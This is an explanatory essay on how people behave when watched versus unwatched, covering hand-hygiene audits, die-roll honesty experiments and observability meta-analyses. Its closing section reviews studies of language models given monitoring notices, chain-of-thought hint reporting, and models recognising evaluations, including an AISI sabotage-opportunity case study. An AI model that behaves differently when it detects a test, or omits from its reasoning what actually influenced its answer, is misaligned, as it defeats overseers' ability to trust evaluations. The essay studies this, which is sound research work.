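Many hospitals send auditors to count how often staff clean their hands when they should. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, studied how staff behaved around these auditors in two units of a Canadian hospital. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked the auditors' locations. According to Medical News Today, the auditors did not announce themselves but wore white coats, and the analysis covered 12 audits.

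Staff used each hallway dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it. At the same time, they used each dispenser out of the auditor's sight 1.48 times an hour, so the difference did not come from a busy time of day. A week earlier, the rate at the dispensers the auditors later watched was only 1.07, so a convenient location is unlikely to explain the difference. One to five minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the increase began within minutes of the auditor's arrival. Dispensers inside patients' rooms, where auditors seldom went, showed no significant change.

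Staff used the dispensers 2.5 to 3.5 times as often in front of an auditor, depending on the comparison. If staff had the same number of reasons to clean their hands in every condition, and the rules required all the extra uses, then even a perfect audit score would mean that staff cleaned their hands on at most 40% of the required occasions when no auditor was in sight (1.50/3.75). Audits could overstate hand-cleaning by less than this, because the dispensers counted all uses, necessary or not, and a nervous nurse may clean her hands twice.

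The staff knew the system was recording them, but not what the researchers wanted to find out. It recorded them whether or not an auditor was there, so the recording can't explain the difference between the two conditions. It may have raised the hand-cleaning rate in both, in which case staff who weren't recorded at all would clean their hands even less.

### How far audits overstate everyday practice

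Other hospitals have found anything from a large gap to none. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, included only nine studies that compared routine open audits with a hidden or automatic measure at the same time. The estimated effects ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. The review's abstract puts the low end at −6.9%, so in at least one study staff seem to have done slightly worse in front of an auditor. The median is only a rough guide because some studies measured the share of required occasions on which staff cleaned their hands, and others counted how many times per hour they did so.

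Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure unwatched behaviour. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of the required occasions. An electronic system put the rate at 70.6% during the same periods, and at 40.3% when no observer was there. Because both of these figures come from the same system, the 30-point gap between them doesn't reflect differences between human and electronic measurement. But the system ran day and night, so some of the gap could reflect the hours that observers didn't cover.

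Unlike a dispenser, a covert observer can judge whether an occasion called for clean hands. At a hospital in Taiwan, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) found hand-hygiene rates of 78% under open observation and 55% under covert observation (*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*). In nine intensive care units in Iran, however, Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025) found rates of 58.4% under open observation and 60.3% under covert observation, a difference that chance could easily explain (*Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*).

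Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff take hygiene seriously whether or not they are watched, or are used to being observed. That can't be the whole explanation, since the São Paulo unit also provided intensive care. The observers in Iran may also have applied different standards. Infection control staff did the open audits, and nurses from the units did the covert ones. The open audits found that staff cleaned their hands 22% of the time after touching a patient's surroundings, while the covert audits found 47%. It is hard to see why knowing they were watched would halve the rate for that one kind of contact.

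In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) followed the effect hour by hour in a German intensive care unit. On ten mornings, a student openly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands in two rooms. Wi-Fi dispensers recorded every use in those rooms and the neighbouring ones, including on days without an observer. Staff used the dispensers more as soon as the student began observing, and returned to their usual level as soon as the student finished. The student did not record how much liquid they used each time, and this stayed about the same, at 2.9 ml when observed and 2.8 ml when not.

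Rahe and colleagues reduce the observed hand-cleaning rate of 70% by about a quarter, which gives an everyday rate of 53%. Their own averages suggest a larger reduction, because staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour when observed and 2.6 times on other days. Reducing the 70% by the same third would give an everyday rate of about 47%.

| Setting | Observer present | No known observer | Ratio |
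|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues, hallway dispensers | 3.75 uses an hour | 1.50 uses an hour | 2.5 |
| São Paulo, electronic record | 70.6% | 40.3% | 1.8 |
| Rahe and colleagues, uses per patient | 3.9 an hour | 2.6 an hour | 1.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, covert observers | 78% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Zand and colleagues, covert observers | 58.4% | 60.3% | 1.0 |

*Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, studied transplant wards in Toronto, where the effect lasted a little longer than in Germany. Purssell and colleagues report that the rate rose from 4.08 uses per hour before an audit to 5.72 during it, was still 5.6 shortly afterwards, and fell to 4.06 an hour later. Neither study provides evidence that audits create lasting habits.

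Official guidelines differ on how to handle this. The American guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advises hospitals not to measure routine compliance by open observation, though it still recommends open observation for correcting mistakes on the spot. The World Health Organization prefers open audits and advises against covert ones, because staff who discover a secret observer may resent it. Inflated scores are a problem for anyone who relies on a test that its subjects can recognise, including developers whose language models behave differently in tests and in use.

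Open audits may still be adequate for comparing groups if being watched raises each group's hand-washing rate by a similar amount. *Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses*, a meta-analysis, found that nurses' compliance was 7 percentage points higher than physicians' under both open and covert observation. In Iran, however, nurses had the highest rate in the open audits and physicians had the highest in the covert ones.

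### Die rolls that only one person sees

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, measured lies about something only the liar had seen, without identifying any individual liar. At the end of other experiments in Zurich, they gave each student a die to roll in private. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students typed in what they had rolled while the experimenters waited in another room. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number showing at the end could not be used to check their reports.

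Researchers can't tell whether one person who reports a 5 is lying, but they can estimate how much lying there was in a large group, because about one person in six should roll each number.

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 389 first-time participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

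Reports of 4 and 5 together exceeded the share expected from honest reporting by about 29 percentage points, so at least 29% of the students must have lied. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, which paid nothing, so the 6.4% who reported one were presumably telling the truth. Consistently honest people have a one in six chance of rolling a 6, so they made up about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. This is an upper limit, because some of those who reported a 6 might have lied after a different roll.

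People who always claim the maximum would report a 5 whatever they rolled. Reports of 5 exceeded the share expected by chance by 18.3 percentage points, but this excess leaves out the one in six of these people who actually rolled a 5. Multiplying by 6/5 to include them shows that people who always claim the maximum made up at most 22% of the group. The rest, around four in ten, either lied by less than they could have or lied only after some rolls.

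These estimates are less exact than they look, because multiplying a small percentage by six also multiplies its error. With 389 students, the confidence interval for the honest share runs from about 24% to 53%. The method also can't identify individual liars. This protects the participants, but it would make the method useless to a hospital that wanted to know which ward to retrain.

Students would have averaged 2.50 francs if everyone had reported honestly and 5 francs if everyone had claimed the maximum. They averaged about 3.52, so they took roughly 41% of what they could have gained by lying, which is high by international standards. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 such experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people took only about a quarter of the possible gain on average, though nobody could have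 proved that they had lied.

#### Hiding the reports as well

The experimenters in Zurich couldn't see the die, but they knew who had reported a 5 and might have suspected a lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested whether this mattered. Each student got an envelope with five one-franc coins, took out the payment for their roll and sealed the rest in a second envelope. In one version, 140 students left the second envelope on their desks, where the experimenters could later match it to a person. In the other, 137 students dropped it into a box by the door.

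Students took about 3.42 francs on average in both versions. The share who took all five coins was 29% when the experimenters could trace the envelope and 33% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in Barmettler and colleagues' experiments, there was no sign that people behave very differently just because the experimenter can find out what they did. However, even students with traceable envelopes could take all five coins and plausibly claim to be honest, because one in six of them should have rolled the number that entitled them to all five.

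#### Why so many people claimed four francs

A selfish liar has no reason to claim 4 francs when 5 are just as easy to get. A simple dislike of large lies doesn't explain the extra fours either. Someone willing to exaggerate by one franc will report a 4 after rolling a 3, but will also report a 5 after rolling a 4, so the group's total number of reported fours stays the same.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think that people who claim 4 are disguising the lie, because a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. When they asked other newcomers to guess the results, the average guess was 28% for fives and 17% for fours, so a 4 did seem more believable. But students also claimed extra fours when their envelopes were untraceable. They may have wanted to seem honest to themselves, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-image.

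Some participants may have felt greedy taking the maximum. In a further version, 34 students chose any payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, so nobody had to lie. Five still took less than 5 francs. Low claims in the die game are therefore not always evidence of honesty.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, compared reports that the experimenter could check with reports that nobody could check. In one version, participants opened a box on a computer screen to see a number from 1 to 10, and the experimenter could look up the number afterwards. In the other, they drew a slip of paper from an envelope and only they knew what was on it. Higher reports paid more in both versions. More people told partial lies, claiming less than the maximum, when nobody could check. This fits the idea that people tell partial lies to disguise their lying,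 since a modest claim can fool someone who has to guess the true number, but a liar whose number is on record might as well claim the maximum.

#### The second time

The students in Zurich were new to the die game, and some may not have trusted the promise of secrecy. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran the game after many different experiments, so 111 students happened to play it twice.

| Payoff reported, in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
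|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 11.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 20.7% | 31.5% |
| Second time | 4.5% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 25.2% | 52.3% |

By these figures, the group took about 26% of the possible gain the first time and 61% the second time. The increase fits the idea that people behave well in private because they suspect that secrets get out. The students may also have concluded that the experimenters expected lying, or regretted being honest when others were not. Some were probably honest both times, since the 25 students who reported 3 francs or less the second time had reported high and low numbers about equally often the first time, as honest people would.

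Testing newcomers for only one round may therefore make people look more honest than they would be once they were used to the secrecy, so the finding that people take only a quarter of what they could calls for caution.

### Missed hand-washing and deliberate lies

Hospital audits suggest that people behave much worse when nobody is looking, while die-roll experiments suggest that they behave surprisingly well. The two kinds of study make different comparisons. Srigley and colleagues measured how differently people behave with and without an observer. A die-roll experiment usually compares private reports with complete honesty and with complete selfishness, so it measures how honest people are in private but not how much an audience would change them. By the die-roll standard, the staff in São Paulo did not do so badly either, since they cleaned their hands on 40% of the required occasions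 with no observer there, when they could have skipped it every time.

The acts also differ in that a student who rolls a 2 can hardly type in another number by accident, while a nurse hurrying from one bed to the next may forget the dispenser. Rahe and colleagues argue that their staff knew exactly what to do and did it only when somebody was keeping count. But a person with a clipboard also reminds staff of the rule, and a reminder would produce the same rapid rise and fall. To separate the effect of being watched from that of being reminded, a hospital would need a reminder that was as noticeable as an auditor but recorded nothing. It would serve the same purpose as the civic duty letter in Michigan.

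## How large the human gap is and what makes it larger

The experiments described so far found anything from no gap, among intensive care staff in Iran, to a doubling of help in Zurich. Bradley and colleagues averaged 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants in total. People were more prosocial when watched, with an average correlation (*r*) of 0.141 (confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175).

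A correlation is hard to picture, but simple formulas convert it into more familiar measures. The standardised difference is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.282 / 0.990 = 0.285

so watched people were more prosocial by a little over a quarter of the ordinary spread among individuals. Squaring *r* gives 0.02, which means that being watched accounted for about 2% of the variation in what people did. Now suppose we pick one watched and one unwatched person at random. The chance that the watched person is the more generous of the two is

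Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(0.20) = 0.58

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. If being watched made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

The formula for *d* assumes that the two groups are equally large. The 58% also assumes that generosity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Dictator games don't fit that assumption, because many people give either nothing or exactly half, so many pairs would tie. For a yes-or-no choice where about half of people say yes, an *r* of 0.141, or 2% of the variation, corresponds to a gap of about 14 percentage points, such as 57% when watched and 43% when unwatched.

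The average also includes 49 results from experiments with no real audience, such as those that used pictures of eyes. These averaged 0.100, while the 80 results with a real audience averaged about 0.17. Averages were similar whether the audience knew people by name or face (0.172) or only by an ID number (0.167). However, the differences between the three kinds of observability could be due to chance (p = 0.167).

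### Why the average predicts single cases badly

The confidence interval shows how precisely Bradley and colleagues estimated the average, not what to expect in a new setting. They estimate that about 99% of the variation in the results came from real differences between the experiments, and the rest from chance. That percentage is high partly because some experiments were very large, which makes even small real differences stand out. The standard deviation of the true effects is more informative. They estimate it at 0.179, which is larger than the average itself.

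If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.21 and 0.46, and about one in five is below zero. For a good deed that roughly half of people do, being watched could do anything from lowering the rate by 20 points to raising it by 45. Some of the negative effects may well be real. Bradley and colleagues cite field experiments in Morocco in which people gave less to charity when observed, perhaps because Islamic norms favour giving in secret.

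The huge number of participants is less reassuring than it looks. When true effects vary this much, the usual method gives each result a weight of

1 / (0.179² + 1/(*n* − 3))

where *n* is the number of participants. An experiment with 100 people then counts about three quarters as much as one with 100,000. The average therefore depends heavily on small experiments, which are the most prone to publication bias. Bradley and colleagues found no sign of such bias with two standard methods, and leaving out any one result moved the average only between 0.135 and 0.144. But both methods look for small experiments with suspiciously large effects, and they work poorly when effects also differ for many other reasons. Nobody seems to have published a newer average for observability in general, or one with stronger corrections for bias.

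A later experiment with 18,411 people found a much smaller effect. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had them play a prisoner's dilemma online. Players had 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who received twice that amount. In six of their 12 decisions, players knew that their choices would appear on a website under a nickname of two letters and two numbers. They gave only about 0.12 units more in those six. Judging by the spread among players in a pilot study, that is a *d* of roughly 0.04, about an eighth of the average in the meta-analysis.

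Most of these people played for imaginary money. In three countries some played for real money, with no detectable difference in the effect of publicity. The remoteness of the audience is a more likely reason for the small gap. Nobody could trace the nicknames to a person, and the players had no reason to think anyone who mattered to them would visit the website.

### Features that go with a larger gap

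Bradley and colleagues also compared experiments with different designs and found five significant differences. The number of results behind each average is in brackets.

| Comparison | Larger average *r* | Smaller average *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Onlookers who only watch / no real observer | 0.352 (12) | 0.100 (49) |
| Others can respond later in the experiment / they can't | 0.248 (24) | 0.119 (110) |
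| Repeated decisions / a single decision | 0.269 (25) | 0.106 (94) |
| Social dilemmas, such as public goods games / bargaining games, such as dictator games | 0.251 (26) | 0.119 (74) |
| Laboratory / field or online | 0.170 (99) | 0.077 (35) |

By the same conversion as before, an *r* of 0.352 means a 70% chance that the watched person is more generous than the unwatched one, and an *r* of 0.077 means a 54% chance. The average gap outside the laboratory is thus about as large as the one in the invented honesty-box example.

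These features tend to occur together. A public goods game is usually played in a laboratory, often lasts several rounds and may let players respond to one another. When Bradley and colleagues put the significant features into a single regression, only repetition remained significant, and its confidence interval (0.003 to 0.276) barely excluded zero. We therefore can't tell from the meta-analysis which of the other features matter independently.

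Repetition may increase the gap because players have time to build a reputation, or because people contribute more when they see others do so. Part of the difference could also come from measurement. Averaging a person's choices over ten rounds cancels out much of the random variation, which makes the same gap in coins larger relative to the spread. If any two choices by the same person correlate at 0.5, averaging ten of them would raise an *r* of 0.106 to about 0.14. This is well below 0.269, so measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

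The evidence that consequences matter is better. In the German experiment with two assumed names, contributions were 18 or 19 points higher under the name that could earn later rewards. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* suggests that some consequences matter more than others. People gave significantly more when the recipient might gossip about them, but not when the recipient could reject the offer.

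Bradley and colleagues suggest that being watched has larger effects in social dilemmas because more people are watching. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* gives some reason to doubt this. In both smaller and larger groups, players cooperated much more when they could choose partners by reputation than in an anonymous game.

#### Onlookers with nothing at stake

The large effect of passive onlookers surprised Bradley and colleagues, who had expected fellow players to matter most because they can reward or punish. In one of these experiments, the onlookers stood directly behind people as they played a public goods game. Bradley and colleagues think the effect may come from such close scrutiny, or from players' worry about meeting the onlooker again outside the laboratory. But the average effect is based on only 12 results, and its interval runs from 0.225 to 0.478.

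Onlookers can also change behaviour in ordinary life. Wang and Camerer's *Allocators are more prosocial when affected agents can visually eavesdrop* describes a study in which outside examiners went to randomly chosen classrooms in Italian schools. Test scores in those classrooms were about 5% to 8% lower. Less cheating probably explains the lower scores, since the pupils didn't report feeling more anxious.

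In Wang and Camerer's own experiment, the observer did have something at stake. Dictators chose between two divisions of money and had to uncover the amounts on a screen with the mouse. In one version, the recipient could see by screen-sharing which amounts the dictator looked at, which took away the dictator's excuse of not having known. In both versions, recipients learned the choice itself only at the end. Observed dictators spent longer looking at what the recipient would get and chose less selfishly.

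#### The experimenter as an audience

The average gap is larger in double-blind experiments (0.178 across 18 results) than in single-blind ones (0.130 across 106 results), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328). A difference in this direction would be expected, because in a single-blind experiment the experimenter can find out what even the "unwatched" participants did, so they have less privacy. The lack of a clear difference agrees with Barmettler and colleagues' finding that the experimenter's knowledge matters little, although 18 results are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

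The gap also did not differ significantly by whether people had earned the money, whether they gave money or some other kind of help, or whether researchers measured how much people gave or how many gave anything.

### The experiments side by side

The table below lists the main gaps from earlier sections and two others. One is from Romano and colleagues' pilot study, in which 369 people gave away 4.62 of their 10 units in public and 4.27 in private. The other is from a small 1989 study of handwashing in public toilets, cited by Wang and Camerer.

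| Behaviour | What the observer could learn | Watched | Unwatched | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving anything in a $10 dictator game (Forsythe's game and the cardboard box) | The experimenter learns each person's gift | 79% | 36% | 43 | 2.2 |
| Washing hands in a public toilet | Someone present sees it | 80% | 40% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Helping in the Zurich game | Later partners see the last five choices | 74% | 37% | 37 | 2.0 |
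| Splitting $20 equally, Wisconsin students | Everyone knows that the dictator decided, not chance | 69% | 34% | 35 | 2.0 |
| Cleaning hands in a São Paulo hospital | An auditor sees it | 71% | 40% | 30 | 1.8 |
| Contributing to a common pot under two names | Later donors see the record | 63% | 44% | 19 | 1.4 |
| Giving half of $10, Canadian students | Others in the room see each person's gift | 62% | 54% | 9 | 1.2 |
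| Voting in Michigan | Neighbours see who voted | 38% | 32% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Signing up to prevent blackouts in California | Neighbours see names | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6 | 2.9 |
| Not claiming the maximum for a die roll | The experimenter can trace the claim but can't check it | 71% | 67% | 4 | 1.1 |
| Share of units given in the online pilot study | Website visitors see a nickname | 46% | 43% | 4 | 1.1 |
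| Voting in Wisconsin | Neighbours see who voted | 66% | 65% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cleaning hands in Iranian intensive care | An auditor sees it | 58% | 60% | −2 | 1.0 |

People described as unwatched in these experiments were often only less watched. The unwatched voters in Michigan had still received a reminder of civic duty, and their voting records were public too. The experiment with Wisconsin students always revealed how much the recipient got, but chance sometimes made it unclear who was responsible.

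No gap in the table is between 10 and 18 points, although the average in the meta-analysis corresponds to about 14 points for a common act. The large gaps at the top partly reflect selection, since striking results become famous. The first row is the least reliable because it compares two experiments with differently worded instructions.

The amount the audience learns can't explain the order of the rows. Michigan voters' neighbours would know their names and addresses, yet the gap was only 6 points. In Zurich, where partners saw only a stranger's score, the gap was 37 points. Players in Zurich knew that every later donor would see their score before deciding whether to help them, while Michigan voters could only guess whether their neighbours would read the chart or care about it.

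Timing and effort may also matter. Handwashing takes a few seconds, and the observer is there at the moment of choice. Someone who gets a letter about voting has eleven days to forget it and then has to travel to a polling station. But audiences don't always matter more when the act is easy. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, reports that visibility has a stronger effect when cooperating requires a sacrifice and brings no personal gain, because such acts make a person look more generous.

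The gap also depends on how many people could still change their behaviour, which is one reason the letters did so little in Wisconsin. Sign-ups nearly tripled in California, which Van Lange and Manesi use as a leading example of the power of observability, but the ratio is so large mainly because few people signed up by code.

### People who respond more than others

Even within one experiment, people differ in how much an audience affects them. Engelmann and Fischbacher found that a quarter of their players in Zurich helped only when they could gain from it, and a fifth helped no more in public than in private. A plausible explanation is that generous people would help anyway and less generous people need a reason to.

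In *Altruism and Indirect Reciprocity*, Simpson and Willer (2008) sorted people into egoists and altruists before the experiment. Egoists behaved prosocially only when a third party would see their decision and could reward it. Altruists tended to behave prosocially either way. A second study found the same pattern, but the two studies had only 89 and 70 participants.

Rotella and colleagues did not confirm the result, since publicity raised the egoists' gifts only slightly more than the prosocial students'. If a difference of that size is real, an experiment would need more than 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rotella and colleagues also note that their test was milder, because their audience could only see the decisions, while the third party in the earlier study could act on them. The original finding therefore remains uncertain.

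In *Who cares about social image?*, Friedrichsen and Engelmann (2018) emailed people before they came to a German laboratory and offered them either a bar of fair trade chocolate or a larger amount of ordinary chocolate as a reward. In the laboratory, they stated the most they would pay for a bar of each kind. Some did so privately, and others had to stand up and announce their figures to the group.

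Among the 121 participants, only those who had chosen ordinary chocolate offered significantly more extra money for fair trade in public than in private. In public, their offers no longer differed significantly from those of participants who had chosen fair trade chocolate. Friedrichsen and Engelmann conclude that people who care less about the cause may care more about appearing to care. But only 32 participants had chosen ordinary chocolate, and they were split between the public and private versions.

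In the Michigan letters experiment, by contrast, which had a much larger sample, frequent and infrequent voters responded about equally once the analysis allowed for their different starting rates. Less prosocial people may therefore show a larger gap because they have more room to change, even if they care no more about their reputation than anyone else.

Wealth does not fully fit the rule either. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* reports that the correlation between social class and prosocial behaviour was 0.065 in public settings and 0.016 in private ones. People of higher social class, who were slightly more prosocial, also seemed to respond slightly more to an audience. Both correlations are tiny, and they come from different studies rather than from the same people observed in public and in private.

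Being influenced by an audience also depends on thinking about what others will think. Hamilton and Lind describe an experiment in which most adults donated more when observed, but autistic participants did not. Both groups did better on a perceptual task when watched, so the autistic participants did respond to the observer. A later study found the same difference in donations. The evidence on children is less clear. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* found no significant difference between 33 autistic children and 33 non-autistic children, and the non-autistic children did not respond to being observed at all.

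People's response to being watched may develop partly with age. In one dictator game that Hamilton and Lind review, only children over nine responded to being watched by their peers, though other experiments found that five-year-olds share more and steal less when someone is looking. In the meta-analysis, participants' age made no difference to the size of the effect.

Observers seem to know that an audience can make selfish people look kind. In Simpson and Willer's second study, participants rewarded people less for good deeds done with a reputation at stake than for good deeds done in private. Egoists discounted public good deeds more than altruists did.

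## Language models told that they are watched or unwatched

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or carries out tasks. Researchers can easily compare its watched and unwatched behaviour by changing a sentence or two in the prompt, the text the model receives before it responds. They can give the same model the same choice hundreds of times, with and without an audience, and each time it responds without any memory of earlier trials.

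But a model told in its prompt that it is watched or unwatched may not believe it, or may believe it and behave no differently. Here, a model "believes" a statement if it treats the statement as true in its answers or written reasoning. People can also doubt what an experimenter tells them, as some dictator-game players with cardboard boxes may have done. Most experiments in which a model is told about an audience record the prompt and the model's behavior, but not whether the model believed what it was told.

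### A prisoner's dilemma with and without a record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the human helping games. Five models played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does.

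Each opponent was a record in the prompt, with a list of recent moves and a score from −5 to +5. In half of the 1,000 trials, the model received a notice that future opponents would see its choice. In the other half, it received a notice that its choice was anonymous and that nobody would record it. No future opponent actually saw the model's choices, so the public trials resembled Cañigueral and Hamilton's experiment, in which people wrongly believed that a woman in a video clip could see them.

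| Rise in cooperation | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| When the choice was public | 11.6 points | 3.9 points |
| When the opponent's score was high, compared with low | 53.2 points | 37.2 points |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, while instruction-tuned models answer more directly. The first figure for reasoning models is close to the 14 points that the human meta-analysis implies for a common act. If each average is based on 1,000 decisions, chance could move it by about six points either way, so the instruction-tuned models may not have responded to publicity at all. At some opponent scores, they cooperated more in private.

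The public notice announced an audience, but it also stated that cooperating would add 1 to the model's reputation and defecting would subtract 1, which marks cooperation as the better act. The neighbours letter in the Michigan voting experiment had the same problem, because part of its effect came from a reminder of civic duty.

The rule may also have changed the payoffs. Suppose a model adds the reputation point to its score from the game. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 1 = 4 and defecting 5 − 1 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 1 = 1 and defecting 1 − 1 = 0. Cooperating does at least as well as defecting in both cases, so a model could choose it without caring what others think. Jung and colleagues found that reasoning models often calculated the payoff of a single round explicitly, so the changed payoffs could be one reason they responded more. Researchers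 could test this explanation by keeping the rule but telling the models that nobody would see their reputation score.

All five models were small, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the leading commercial models may behave differently. Jung and colleagues report the effect of publicity only as averages for the three reasoning models and the two instruction-tuned models, which may hide large differences within each group. In another of their tests, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, while Olmo-3-7B-Think, also a reasoning model, hardly distinguished between them. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total widened Qwen's difference to 80 points. Wording that did not mention an audience could thus change a model's cooperation more than announcing an audience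 did.

### Notices that someone is monitoring

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, partly so that people can check what influenced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether warning models about such checks makes them more open. Eleven models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. In some trials, Mehta added a note to the prompt saying that the reasoning was "being monitored and logged" and should accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

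The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials without the note and 21.8% with it (p = 0.38). The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 4 points, so a large average effect is unlikely. Four of the models mentioned hints more often with the note and seven less often. Claude Opus 4 went from 7% to 15% and Grok 4 from 21% to 18%, but each model had only about 200 trials per condition, so most of the changes in individual models could be due to chance.

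Mehta also tried sterner notes. In the strongest, models were told that a safety researcher would review their responses, that openness would earn better ratings and that hidden influences would be flagged. Models mentioned the hint in 39.5% of trials with this note, compared with 33.2% with the plain note in the same experiment. With about 220 trials for each note, that difference could also be due to chance.

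Mentioning a hint is not a prosocial act in the way giving money is. The models chose the hinted answer in only about 22% of all trials, and someone who ignores bad advice has little reason to report it. Mehta argues that the models left the hints out deliberately, because when asked afterwards they confirmed seeing one 99.4% of the time. But models told to look for hints also reported them in 68% of trials that contained none. A model's "yes" to a leading question about a hint is therefore weak evidence that it had noticed the hint earlier.

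In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) measured style instead. In each of 100 debates, four copies of GPT-5.2 argued for ten rounds about whether artificial intelligence is conscious. The prompt described one of five situations, and the main outcome was how much the variety of words the models used increased from the first round to the last.

| What the prompt told the debaters | Increase in variety of words |
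|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observers are evaluating | 24.2% |
| An automated system is evaluating, and no humans are watching | 22.2% |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% |
| University researchers are the audience but are not evaluating | 17.7% |

Only the situations in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other. The most relevant comparison here, between 24.9% when university researchers were evaluating and 20.6% when nobody was observing, was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. There is also no clear evidence for Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's suggestion that human observers affect the models more than automated ones. Debaters with a passive audience wrote messages about 3% longer than the other debaters did. The prompt can evidently influence style, but a wider vocabulary or a longer message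 benefits nobody, so these results don't measure an observation gap in prosocial behaviour.

### Questionnaires that give themselves away

People tend to describe themselves too favourably on questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In 2024 Aadesh Salecha and colleagues used a standard personality test to look for this bias in language models. They varied how many questions they gave at once, without telling the models that anyone was assessing them. Twenty questions about things like enjoying parties are more obviously a personality test than one such question is.

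As the number of questions grew, the models described themselves as more outgoing, less anxious and more desirable in other ways. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile, and Llama 3's shifted by 0.98. Rewording the questions and changing their order did not remove the bias.

These models are old now, and describing oneself as kind is much easier than acting kindly. But the experiment differs importantly from those with notices, because the models seem to have inferred from the material itself that they were being assessed. Later researchers have asked whether models also recognise tests made up of whole conversations or long tasks.

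### How researchers measure whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this or acts on it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking, in several different ways, whether it comes from a test or from real use. Their collection has 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The score *s* of a transcript is the share of questions to which the model answers "test". The overall result is

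AUROC = P(*s*_test > *s*_real) + ½·P(*s*_test = *s*_real)

This is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

AUROC measures only how well a model's scores rank tests above genuine sessions, so a model with a high AUROC can still often be wrong about individual transcripts. For example, it could score nearly every transcript as a likely test, as long as it scored real tests even higher. In a separate comparison, six models labelled genuine work sessions as tests about half the time.

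Li and colleagues also found two sources of error in earlier measurements. One is that questions that bring out one model's ability can work badly for another, which can lower a score by up to 0.08. The other is the writing style of the model in the transcript. Every model they tested rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, so including many of them among a collection's real examples would make tests look easier to recognise than they are.

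Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself put the idea into its answers, so researchers also count how often models raise the possibility unasked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did both in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 12.7% when it did not. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 36.3% and 26.5%.

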